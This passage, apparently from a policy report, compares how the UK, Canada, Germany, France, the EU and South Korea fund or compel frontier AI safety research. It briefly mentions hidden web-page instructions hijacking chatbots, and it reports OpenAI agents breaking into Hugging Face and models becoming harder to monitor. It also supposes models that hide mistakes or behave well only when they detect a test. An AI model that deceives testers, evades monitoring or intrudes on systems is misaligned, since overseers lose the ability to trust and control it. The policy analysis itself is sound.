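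On an electricity grid, for example, engineers write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves and a list of states it must never reach, such as a blackout. An AI system then proposes a way to run the grid and supplies a proof that, according to the model, the chance of reaching one of those states stays below a chosen limit. A small, simple program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the old controls stay in use.

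The AI system can be secretive or badly behaved, because the checker looks only at its plan and its proof. That suits a public funder, whose researchers do not need the weights. The weak point is the mathematical model. A proof about a model of the grid does not cover faults that the engineers left out, and nobody has a way to write such a model for a chatbot that will discuss anything with anyone. Safeguarded AI might therefore make AI safe to use in power stations but do little to make frontier developers' best-selling products safer.

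ARIA also has a problem with independence. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to stay on as chair. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the government what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. Such appointments are a serious risk for a country that relies on its public funders for independent research.

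### The bill that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, press reports at the time suggested a short bill that would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body. Ministers put the bill off in 2025 and still had not introduced one by early December 2026.

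Pressure grew over the summer. In July an Ada Lovelace Institute report, summarised by MLex (2026), called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It noted that no British regulator can test a system before release or block one it considers too dangerous. Most of its examples were harms such as sexualised deepfakes and biased profiling of prisoners, so a bill based on its recommendations might do much more for citizens' rights than for research on frontier models. Nine days later Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration, without committing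 to any of them.

The other committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt a release. The gap closest to a research requirement is that developers have no duty to produce evidence of safety before release. If Parliament imposed such a duty, and the institute judged existing tests too weak to count as evidence, developers would have to invent better tests or stay out of the British market. How strongly this would push them to do the research depends on how much they want British customers.

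On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs about a letter from the institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which would help with the information problem more than anything in the old bill. But he offered the principles as the start of an international conversation, which he hopes will lead to a "Manchester Compact". Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham wanted international principles before a British bill.

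### Canada

Canada opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the federal innovation department. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives the institute's first budget as 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. CIFAR received 27 million of that to run a programme in which researchers propose their own projects. The National Research Council, a federal laboratory, has a leading role in a second stream of research that follows the government's priorities. At the launch, officials had not decided whether the institute would try to test models before release.

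CIFAR chose to begin its programme with known and emerging risks and to leave aside the possibility that a far more intelligent AI might threaten human survival (Lowey, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, 2025). Its first ten "catalyst" grants, in June 2025, funded work on subjects such as misinformation and trustworthy AI models. A month later CIFAR and the Canadian AI Safety Institute joined Britain's Alignment Project, whose two questions are about the kind of AI whose risks CIFAR had set aside. Canada's modest contribution gave it a share in research that its own programme was not at first designed to fund.

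In June 2026 a new national strategy gave the institute another 50 million dollars, partly for evaluating AI models and publishing the results. The strategy also promised about 70 more research posts and 130 million dollars to turn AI research into businesses, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). Canada's only serious attempt at an AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have let a minister order an audit of a risky system or stop its use, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

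### What a funder cannot order

Suppose a team with an Alignment Project grant finds that small models learn to hide their mistakes when training rewards them for sounding confident. The team needs a frontier developer to repeat the experiment on one of the largest models. The British institute can ask a developer to do this, and it will probably get a reply because several of the institute's senior staff used to work at such companies. The company may already have run the experiment and kept the result private. If it hasn't, it can decline on the grounds that it has no computing capacity to spare.

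Public funders still have considerable influence over everybody else. Sixty grants can draw good mathematicians into a young field, and a CIFAR programme that favours research on misinformation over research on loss of control will, within a few years, have trained students who know about misinformation. The funders' choice of questions matters most when researchers outside the AI companies can answer them without the companies' help.

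Canada has now tried a more ambitious way round the problem by funding a different kind of model. In September 2026 the federal government put 150 million dollars into LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Germany added 100 million euros (Yoon, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer*, 2026). The Canadian grant is one and a half times the total Ottawa has promised its safety institute. LawZero wants to build an AI that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own, and that could judge whether another system's actions are dangerous. Its researchers will own their weights, so they can run any experiment they can afford, though their budget is far smaller than a frontier developer's. If LawZero's model works, frontier developers will be free to use it but not required to.

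## Coordinated market economies: Germany, France and the European Union

Apart from its single large grant to LawZero, Germany usually funds research through organisations that firms, ministries and scientists have run together for decades. Those organisations have done a fair amount of AI safety research, most of it on cars, factories and aircraft. The power to demand anything from the companies that train the largest models lies with the European Union (EU), whose rules bind Germany, France and 25 other countries.

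### How Germany shares the cost of research

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim. The next year, local boiler owners formed an association to share the cost of engineers who would inspect their boilers, since no single brewery could have kept such experts busy. Owners in other cities did the same. Prussia later exempted members of such associations from state inspection and accepted the associations' inspections instead. These associations grew into the TÜV companies, which now inspect cars, lifts and medical devices and run a joint laboratory that studies how to test AI.

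Germany's Fraunhofer Society has about 75 institutes and spends some 3.5 billion euros a year. The government provides a little under a third of that as basic funding. The institutes earn the rest from firms and from competitions for public projects, so they tend to study what industry wants. The Helmholtz Association has 18 larger centres and a budget of more than 6 billion euros a year. Roughly two-thirds of that comes from the government, so its scientists can work on problems that have no immediate customer.

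The economics ministry also spends roughly 180 million euros a year on "industrial collective research" into problems that a whole sector shares. About a hundred research associations, each tied to a branch of industry, choose the topics. An institute does the work, firms advise it and contribute staff time or materials, and any firm in the sector may use the results. The scheme comes close to solving the problem of the six developers and the 30 million dollar method, because taxpayers cover much of the cost and the association knows which methods are worth having, while officials usually do not.

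### Safety research for cars and factories

German carmakers used this kind of arrangement to find out whether they could trust a neural network to spot pedestrians. The project, KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI"), began in 2019 as part of a programme led by the car industry's association, the VDA. Volkswagen headed a consortium of 24 partners that included rival carmakers, parts suppliers and research institutes. The project had a budget of 41 million euros over three years, of which the economics ministry paid 19.2 million.

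The partners took a network that finds pedestrians in camera images, searched for the conditions in which it failed, and developed ways to reduce those failures. They then tried to turn the results into an assurance case, the structured argument that a safety engineer presents to an inspector. Rivals had good reason to do this together, because a court or an inspector judging one carmaker's argument will want to know what the rest of the industry considers adequate. An argument that only one company accepts is therefore much less persuasive.

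Other German bodies work on what an inspector should ask for. Fraunhofer's institute for intelligent analysis and information systems published a catalogue in 2021 for assessing whether an AI application is reliable, secure, fair and open to human control. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has written criteria for auditing AI cloud services and, with the TÜV companies' association, has studied ways to test neural networks. The BSI's whole budget is a little over 200 million euros a year, most of it for ordinary cybersecurity. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), a member of Helmholtz, has an Institute for AI Safety and Security that studies AI in aircraft, vehicles and energy systems.

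Another Helmholtz centre, CISPA in Saarbrücken, does work closer to frontier models. In 2023 its researchers helped show that instructions hidden in a web page can take over a chatbot that reads the page. They could do this because anyone can give a chatbot a web page to read. CISPA also coordinates ELSA, a European network on secure and safe AI that started with about 7.5 million euros from the EU.

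German safety research follows German industry, much as Hall and Soskice would have expected. The country has large carmakers that know how their products fail and will discuss this with one another. It has no frontier developer, and its best-known candidate, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, stopped competing to build the largest models in 2024. A consortium like KI Absicherung could not study whether a frontier model deceives its testers, because none of its members would have such a model.

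This may explain why Germany went abroad to fund LawZero. The grant is more than five times what the economics ministry put into KI Absicherung, and it funds a kind of AI that German firms do not make. No sector association had to approve the grant, and probably none would have requested it.

### France

France fits the theory badly. Hall and Soskice left it between their two types, and the political scientist Vivien Schmidt has argued that it is a third type, in which the state plays a much larger part. Senior officials and the heads of large companies often attended the same few elite schools, and some officials move from ministries to company boards. Coordination therefore depends much more on personal ties than on associations.

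The state can still assemble a consortium when the firms are large and few. From 2021 to 2024, the 45-million-euro programme Confiance.ai brought Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and other companies together with public laboratories to develop methods for building trustworthy AI into critical products. It closely resembled KI Absicherung in size and subject. France and Germany reached the same kind of research by different routes, which suggests that what a country's firms make matters at least as much as how they coordinate.

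In January 2025, just before hosting an international AI summit, France also announced an institute for frontier models, the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA). It brings together four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory, and a group of officials who study digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economics ministry steer it. INESIA has no legal identity, so its members do the work with their own staff and budgets. Like Britain's institute, it cannot order a developer to do anything.

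France has one developer from which it might want to require safety research. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, trains general-purpose models, and by outside estimates at least one of them is large enough to face the strictest European rules. The company has close ties to the state. Cédric O, a former digital minister, advised the founders and held shares. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on the committee that advised the government on generative AI. The public investment bank, Bpifrance, is a shareholder, and the armed forces are a customer.

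Through these ties, the French government could in principle make safety research a condition of defence contracts, or ask for it as a shareholder. Neither side has announced doing so. So far, companies seem to have influenced government more than government has influenced them. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI law, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for the models that AI products are built on. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. At the time, French and German officials each had a national champion to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

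France and Germany failed to keep binding rules out of the EU's AI Act, but they got some of what they wanted on codes. The Act puts duties on developers of the largest models and lets them use a code of practice to show that they comply. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, describes how EU rules, markets and shared infrastructure shape what France does at home. France helped to write those rules, which now bind Mistral more than any French measure does.

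### What the AI Act asks of frontier developers

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text as amended in July 2026, still contains this rule. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, the Commission can change the EU threshold. It can also classify a smaller model as having systemic risk because of the model's abilities or number of users, which California cannot do.

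Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires these developers to test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce EU-wide systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and intrusion.

None of these requires research, though two come close. Developers must test with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". If a university publishes a better test for deception, every developer of a large model should soon be using it. The duty therefore spreads new methods, but it doesn't require anyone to invent them. A developer that finds a better test on its own even has a small reason not to publish it, because doing so would raise what the Commission expects.

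The duty to reduce systemic risks could force research, as a performance-based rule does, but its effect would depend on who decides how much the risks must be reduced.

The Code of Practice leaves most decisions to the developer. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and it was published in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it is voluntary and gives developers a detailed way to comply. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A company that signs writes a framework stating how much risk it will accept, tests its models against that level, and promises not to go ahead if the risk is too high. It must look at four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that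 it complies in another adequate way.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) criticizes this approach because developers choose what counts as safe, which test results settle the matter and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public list of such decisions, which would make developers state each one without telling them how to decide. The list would not itself produce new experiments, but it would show outsiders where a developer stopped testing, which is a good place to start a new one.

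Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognise that its safety chapter "should encourage" developers to advance the state of the art in safety, but this encouragement is not enforceable. A more useful provision asks signatories to include open-ended testing, in which staff probe a model for behaviour they did not expect. This is exploratory research, but the Code doesn't specify how much is enough, so a week of probing by two engineers might count.

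The Code also requires signatories to use independent evaluators. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes this as an answer to companies evaluating their own models. Signatories must give the evaluators generous access, which can include the model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already proven safe, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The second exception could matter a lot, since few people are qualified and many of them work for the developers.

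The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared the Code's third draft with companies' published documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. This suggests that the drafters mainly collected the industry's existing practices and asked everyone to follow them. The Code may still have changed something, because a promise in a company document may be weaker than the matching line in the Code.

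### The AI Office

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these duties. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did.

| Power in the AI Act | What the Commission can get | How it could lead to new safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Documents and information from the developer | Officials learn what the developer already knows |
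| Article 92 | Access to the model for its own staff or outside experts | The Commission's testers run experiments that the developer avoided |
| Article 93 | Safeguards, limits on sale, withdrawal or recall | The developer has to invent a safeguard that does not yet exist, or offers to do research |
| Article 101 | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | Refusing the other demands becomes expensive |

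Alphabet's revenue passed 400 billion dollars in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around 12 billion dollars, far above any in American state law.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act matters most for research, because it lets officials run experiments that the developer never ran. After consulting a board of member states, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer complies when documents have not settled the question. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. It can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the testers do.

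No other law described so far gives a public body this much power. The regulation also lets the Commission immediately block a model from the market if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. The US Commerce Department did something similar to Anthropic in June, but it had to stretch export law to do so.

The Commission has few people to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and in September the New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40. Britain's institute has no legal powers but has more than twice as many technical staff. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

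Outside experts can fill part of the gap, but independence rules may limit whom the Commission can appoint. When it appoints an expert, it has to consider whether that person has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible guard against conflicts of interest, but many of the best testers learned their skills by testing models for developers, so a strict reading would exclude some of the people the Commission most needs.

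The European Union is also paying for some research on safety tests. In 2025 it invited bids for about 9 million euros of technical help with AI safety, mostly for ways to measure the dangers listed in the Code. The same year, it hoped to raise 20 billion euros, partly from private investors, for "gigafactories" where European companies could train large models. Nine million euros can buy a useful set of tests for one generation of models, but those tests will need replacing when the next generation arrives.

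### The first months of enforcement

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, a week before the new powers began. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the main changes. The amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, it also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The Commission had also proposed putting the AI Office in charge of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, as Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* explains.

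Frontier developers got no such delay. The European Commission's copy of the amended Act marks no changes in Article 92, *Article 93* or *Article 101*. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes enforcement as a hybrid because national authorities share the work with the Commission. Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a German or French regulator cannot open its own case against OpenAI under those rules.

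The European Commission has started gently. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical dialogues with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue does not work. The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August, with extra ones for the makers of the largest models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents some of them. The office also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

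By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first public threat of a recall over particular incidents. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail. One of its questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, concerned reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

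If OpenAI has measured how hard its models are to monitor, it must provide the results in response to the Commission's request for information, and it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. If it has not, the Commission could use Article 92 to measure this itself, which would take up a large part of its small team. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

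The Act also has a gap in its coverage of testing before release, when the most worrying experiments happen. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times finding that it was unclear how the Act applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act generally exempts such testing. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so officials will at least know that a model is coming. But a dangerous test inside a laboratory may break no rule in the Act until the model reaches customers.

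Article 93 gives the Commission a way to obtain safety research. When officials talk to a developer about a systemic risk, the developer may offer commitments to reduce it, and the Commission can make them binding. Suppose the AI Office found that a company could not reliably monitor its newest agents. The company might offer to develop better monitoring by a certain date and let outside experts check it. If the Commission made that commitment binding, the company could be fined for breaking it. Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department in June was a similar bargain, but no statute defined what either side could ask for. The Commission has not yet announced any binding commitments under Article 93, and a developer would probably offer one only if it believed the alternative was a recall or a large fine.

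### Harmonised standards

The Code is meant to be temporary. Article 55 lets developers rely on it until a harmonised standard exists, and the German approach influences European law most through these standards.

The process starts when the Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard that covers particular legal duties. It made its main request under the AI Act in 2023. The two bodies' joint committee on AI has members from national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Engineers on the committee write a draft, and the national bodies collect public comments on it and then normally vote. If the Commission finds that the standard covers the law's requirements, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it obeys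 the parts of the law that the standard covers unless someone proves otherwise.

Companies don't have to follow the standard, but most do, because otherwise they have to persuade a regulator that another method works just as well. The people who write a standard therefore have almost as much influence as lawmakers over what companies do.

Those people mostly work for companies. DIN is a private association that the German government has recognised as the national standards body since 1975, and its committees are open to firms willing to pay the fees and send an engineer. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found that 55 per cent of the European AI committee's members came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. American companies such as Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google were represented, usually through a European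 subsidiary. The group opposes leaving such choices to industry, but its count is what one would expect from this system, since trade unions and consumer groups can seldom spare an expert for years of meetings.

Industry's strong presence is partly deliberate, because engineers who build the products know how those products fail and can follow a standard they wrote. But each member may press for tests that its own products already pass.

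The 2023 request covered high-risk systems but not the largest general-purpose models, so no harmonised standard yet exists for the duties in Article 55. Drafting one would be hard because the science on several of the most important subjects is unsettled. Many standards were missing even for ordinary AI. In 2022 the German standards body DIN and its electrical counterpart published a roadmap, with contributions from more than 570 people, that listed 116 subjects on which new standards were needed.

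A standards committee that lacks the science it needs has no laboratory or research budget of its own, and its members' employers pay for their time. It can wait, or hope that a Fraunhofer institute or EU-funded research supplies the answer, but it often writes a standard for the process instead. Such a standard might tell a company to choose a suitable measure of robustness and record the reason for its choice, without saying how robust the system must be. The company can then comply fully without anyone knowing whether the system is safe enough.

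Europe's AI standards missed their first deadline, in April 2025, while the committee writing them waited for research. That November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems and, according to Lawfare, tied the delay to whether the standards were ready. Worries about competitiveness also contributed to the proposal. Still, missing research held up the law, which did not require anyone to do that research.

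The case for standards is stronger where the research already exists. KI Absicherung gave carmakers shared methods, and a standards committee can turn such methods into requirements for every supplier. Grants pay for the research, and standards then spread the results to firms that did no research themselves. This is probably the most reliable way for German safety research to make products safer, and it applies to industries in which German firms lead.

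### Associations without the right members

In coordinated economies, firms share what they know through industry associations because the associations are accountable to them. Europe has such associations but few frontier AI developers to join them. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of eight leading developers included five American-owned companies and three Chinese ones, but not France's Mistral.

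The Commission responded by building something like an association around the Code. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in the drafting, which was chaired by independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio. The large developers had their own meetings with the drafters. After the Code was published, the Commission set up a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

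The Commission chairs the taskforce and can fine its members, a power that the chair of a German association lacks. Developers have good reason to attend because the Commission considers commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, but they have less reason to share embarrassing results. The Oxford comparison is consistent with this, because the Code resembles what the companies had already published about themselves.

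Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, where officials could learn things that companies would not volunteer in meetings. But most of those laboratories are in the United States, so the teams would need the companies' consent and perhaps the US government's.

Europe relies on its market because it cannot rely on membership. A company that wants to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people has to accept the Commission's powers, wherever it trains its models. This works less well when a company can do without European customers for a while. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. It works even less well against Chinese developers that publish their weights, because the Commission can order one of them to withdraw a model but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. However, researchers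 in Saarbrücken or Paris can study the internals of those published models without anyone's permission.

European firms know how frontier models fail in use, which the developers want to learn. A German machine maker that uses an American model in its service manuals will notice mistakes that the developer never sees, and so will its competitors. A sector association could collect these failures and press the developer to fix them, and the AI Office now has a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. But these reports will mostly cover frequent, visible failures that developers already have a commercial reason to fix. A machine maker is unlikely to discover, for example, that a model behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

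## Developmental states: South Korea and Japan

The European Union regulates frontier developers but has hardly any of its own. South Korea is paying companies to become frontier developers, which gives its government leverage the EU lacks. A state that supplies a company's chips can ask for safety research in return, and can stop supplying them if the company does not do it. Korean governments once built up much of the country's industry through this kind of bargain, but they asked for exports.

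### Cheap loans for exports

After a military coup in 1961, Park Chung-hee's government took control of Korea's commercial banks and could decide which companies borrowed and at what interest rate. In the late 1960s exporters paid about 6 per cent a year on loans, while the ordinary bank rate was about 25 per cent. The government also kept out competing imports and required companies to get its permission to enter many industries.

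Many governments subsidised industry in those years with little success. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), Alice Amsden argued that Korea did better because it attached conditions, a principle she called reciprocity. Companies that took cheap credit and protection had to meet targets, mostly for exports. Successful companies got licences to expand into new industries, and the government refused to rescue badly run companies that fell short. When Shinjin, the largest Korean carmaker of the 1960s, lost ground to Hyundai, the government transferred its holdings to the Daewoo group.

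South Korea's exports rose from about 100 million dollars in 1964 to 10 billion in 1977. Economists still disagree about how much of this growth came from the credit policy and how much from a cheaper currency, low wages and access to the American market.

Exports were a very useful target because officials did not need to understand the products. An exporter could get a cheap loan by showing its bank a letter of credit, a foreign bank's promise to pay for the goods. A foreigner's agreement to buy the ships or wigs was all the proof officials needed. Some companies bent the rules by selling abroad at a loss and recovering the money from Korean customers, who could not buy imports instead, but they still had to make something that a foreigner would accept.

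### Safety research as the target

Safety research has no foreign customers, so a ministry that wanted it in return for support would need a measure other than exports. Developers could meet a spending target by relabelling existing work, and would probably meet a target for published papers by writing many short ones.

A better measure might be how well a company's model resists attack. Suppose a ministry supports three teams. Each hands over its model with the safeguards on, and for two weeks the other two teams and some government testers try to make it help with a list of forbidden tasks, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. The ministry records how many hours of expert work each success takes and gives the most chips to the team whose model held out longest. Rivals would be good judges, as foreign customers were, because they gain nothing from flattery.

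This would take some care to set up. A model that refuses every request would win, so the ministry would also have to count refusals of harmless ones. A weak model would also do well because it cannot break into anything, so the ministry would have to score ability as well as safety.

The harder problem is that attackers can only count failures they recognise, so a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test would score highly. An exporter that missed its target had clearly failed, but a team that spends a year looking for signs of deception and finds none may have done excellent work. A contest like this would push companies to improve their safeguards but would do little for the slow, exploratory research they already neglect.

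### A contest for a national model

Korea's science ministry does run a contest, but it is for the ability of AI models. It began in June 2025 to produce a Korean model that performs at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best, as Nam (2026) recounts in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry picked five teams, dropped some, let in a late entrant called Motif Technologies, and in August 2026 cut the number of teams to three: LG AI Research, the phone company SK Telecom and a start-up called Upstage.

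In the August round, benchmarks (standard tests) counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' marks for 35 and users' marks for 25 (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). Each surviving team won six months' use of graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, worth about 40 billion won (30 million dollars).

None of these categories is for safety. Of the 40 benchmark points, 15 came from a government agency's tests and 25 from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines nine benchmarks. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* lists the nine (서, 2026). Eight measure abilities such as coding, physics and handling banking tasks. The ninth measures factual accuracy and how often a model makes things up, which companies have commercial reasons to work on anyway. The experts may have considered safety in their marks, but the ministry did not publish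 a breakdown.

Adding a modest safety score could have changed the result. The gap between the best and worst of the four teams was 4 points on the benchmarks, 2.4 on the experts' marks and 5 on the users' marks, so at most 11.4 points separated first from last overall. A safety test that spread the teams by 4 or 5 points would have mattered about as much as the benchmarks.

The ministry might have found a safety score hard to defend. Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31), but was still eliminated. Officials said its model had done worse on usability. Motif filed an objection and asked for detailed scores and criteria (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Some teams were also rumored to have tuned their models to the benchmarks, though Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no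 sign of this. The ministry had this much trouble even though good tests of ability exist, so a company that lost its chips over a safety score would have much more to dispute.

### What the chips are worth

The common objection to applying Amsden's account today is that large Korean companies have outgrown state credit. The government gave up control of the banks in stages, and groups like LG and SK can now borrow around the world. Thirty million dollars' worth of chips is a small expense for them. Alphabet's capital spending plan for 2026 works out to that much every hour and a half.

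This weakens the government's leverage but doesn't remove it. Upstage would find it much harder than LG to replace the chips, so a safety condition would put the most pressure on the smallest team. An industry official told Nam that people had worried from the start that eliminated companies would seem to lack ability, so even a company that can afford its own chips may want to avoid elimination.

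The government has since decided to offer much more through a new frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won (3.5 billion dollars), of which 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and 800 billion for training data. The state will take shares in return, and companies must match its funding, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The programme will start in March 2027, a month after the ministry expects to choose the contest's two finalists, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

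In early October the ministry had not yet published its criteria for applicants, so it could still make safety research one of them. Reserving 1 per cent of its 4.7 trillion won for this research would provide 47 billion won, more than the 27.4 billion it plans to spend on all AI safety and trust work in 2027. As a shareholder, it could also ask to see the research results.

Korean developers also want the government as a customer. After the National Assembly voted on the 2027 budget on 2 December, people in industry and universities called on the state to create early demand for Korean models (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). The ministry already plans to spend 250 billion won on a free chatbot service that runs on Korean models and can serve 10 million people a day (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). A buyer that size could require evidence about how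 the models fail before letting the public use them.

### The AI Basic Act

Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act promotes the AI industry, for example by supporting data centres and helping small firms adopt AI.

The safety duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act apply to models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, close to California's threshold. Under the government's decree, the model must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report to the science minister on what it has done, but it does not have to do new research.

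The highest fine under the Act is only 30 million won, about 22,000 dollars. A developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order from the minister to comply. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A team that lost its place in the contest would lose chips worth more than 1,300 times the maximum fine, so the ministry has far more power over these companies as their patron than as their regulator.

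The contest's teams may not fall under the safety duties. If each team got 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and ran them at full speed for six months, at the precision developers commonly use for training, the chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, roughly a third of the 10^26 threshold. Chips run much slower than that in real training, so a company would have to add a lot of its own computing power to reach the threshold. The frontier programme's 10,000 newer chips could pass it within months, so the duties may start to matter in Korea just as the grace period ends.

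Foreign developers with Korean users must also follow the Act, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in the country. But they receive no chips or loans from the Korean government, so the fine is nearly the only penalty it can threaten them with.

The Act's other main duties cover "high-impact" AI, in fields such as hiring, lending, medicine and education. In October 2026, all eight people handling these rules at the National Information Society Agency also had other responsibilities, as 최 (2026) reports in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*. The agency's head told parliament he would consider hiring more staff.

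### Six testers

Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government laboratory under the science ministry. The AI Basic Act gives it a legal basis, which Britain's institute lacks. The institute tests AI for skills that could help with hacking or threaten national security, and examines what AI agents do when they act on their own.

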